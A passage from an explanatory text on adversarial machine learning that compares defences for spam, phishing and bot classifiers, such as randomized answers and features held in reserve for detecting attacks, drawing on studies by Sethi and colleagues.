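The secret rules in Kenya were unusually well protected. Each challenge lasted a week, and nobody who had seen the weights for a characteristic later received a secret challenge for the same one. By contrast, the con artist with the SIM cards had months rather than a week, and Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers found the strongest good words by sending test messages. A designer who relies on secrecy may not know when it has ended, so the robust rule is a useful safeguard even if the weights are never published. In Kenya, the robust rules did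 at least as well as the standard ones even when both were secret.

Randomizing a classifier's answers is another way to hide its rule. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, tested a classifier that accepted an input with a probability equal to its confidence that the input was legitimate. Across five datasets, attackers who learned by sending test inputs had about 23% less success on average against this classifier. Attackers regained most of that lost success by sending each test input five times and trusting it only if the classifier accepted it every time.

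### Features held in reserve

Sethi and colleagues also object to giving weight to every informative feature, because attackers may learn from such a classifier to imitate all of them. The defender would then have no informative features left for detecting an attack or training a replacement.

They begin with yes-or-no features that all separate the two classes perfectly, and an attacker who tries random combinations. With five features, the chances are:

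| An input passes if | Random inputs that pass | Passing inputs that look legitimate in all five features |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen feature looks legitimate | 1 in 2 | 1 in 16 |
| Most features look legitimate | 1 in 2 | 1 in 16 |
| All five look legitimate | 1 in 32 | All |

The strictest classifier is the hardest to get past, but any attack that succeeds against it is indistinguishable from legitimate input. A majority vote is no harder to get past than a single feature if the attacker will take any input that passes, as Sethi and colleagues assume. They acknowledge that this result depends on the attacker's goal. A spammer with a particular message to deliver must change one feature to fool the single-feature classifier and up to three to fool the majority vote.

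One study compared a simple linear SVM with an ensemble of 50 SVMs that each used a random half of the features. The data were artificial points, mouse movements of people and bots, phishing pages and two pairs of handwritten digits. Attackers' success rates against the two models differed by an average of one percentage point. This comparison covered only attack success, so it doesn't show that attacks on the simple model are easier to notice.

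Sethi and colleagues used disagreement within an ensemble to measure how noticeable attacks were. They counted a successful attack as detectable if between 25% and 75% of the members classified it as malicious, the range that Smutz and Stavrou labelled "uncertain". They then tested an attack designed to avoid disagreement, which Smutz and Stavrou had not done. The attacker trained an ensemble on the answers to the test inputs and kept only inputs on which its members agreed. The detectable share of attacks fell from 62% to 19% for phishing pages and from 19% to 0.2% for mouse movements.

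Their remedy is to leave a random half of the features out of the deployed classifier and use them only to look for attacks. The table gives the results against the same attacker.

| Data | Clean accuracy, all features → half | Detectable attacks, all features → half | Attacks that fool a model of the reserved half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 100% → 100% | 1% → 17% | 67% |
| Mouse movements | 100% → 100% | 0.2% → 7.5% | 65% |
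| Phishing pages | 93.1% → 89.4% | 19% → 56% | 47% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 97.1% → 95.1% | 22% → 65% | 32% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 99.5% → 94.9% | 16% → 52% | 32% |

Reserving features made attacks more noticeable in every dataset, but about 99% still got past the deployed classifier. The results also don't support relying on one dominant feature, because the classifier with half the features was itself an ensemble of 50 models. Sethi and colleagues don't report how many legitimate inputs would also set off the alarm, so the defender's workload is unknown.

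In the spam example, suppose a filter uses only the sender and holds the five words in reserve. Normally about 5% of all mail combines an innocent-looking sender with mostly spammy words. If every spammer forges the sender, that share jumps to about 50%. The designer will almost certainly notice, but all the spam gets through. The filter that gave the sender and four words one vote each would still have caught at least 80% of it. Holding the words back makes sense only if spammers would otherwise learn to fake the words too, and if the designer can retrain the filter quickly after noticing the jump.

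The reserve also has to stay secret. Sethi and colleagues argue that their method follows the principle that a defence shouldn't depend on a hidden design, because attackers may know that the features exist, just not that they matter. But attackers can often learn which features matter without sending the classifier any test inputs, by training a substitute on their own examples of spam and legitimate mail. If the defender starts blocking inputs because of the reserved features, attackers can also discover them by testing.

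Finally, reserving a random half of the features may be a poor choice. The simulated attackers built inputs from scratch and had no reason to give the reserved features legitimate values. But an attacker who hides malware inside a harmless file copies many of those values without knowing they matter. In network traffic, a classifier that uses packet sizes gains little by reserving byte totals, because padding changes both. Timing would be a better feature to reserve, but only against an attacker who doesn't also delay packets.
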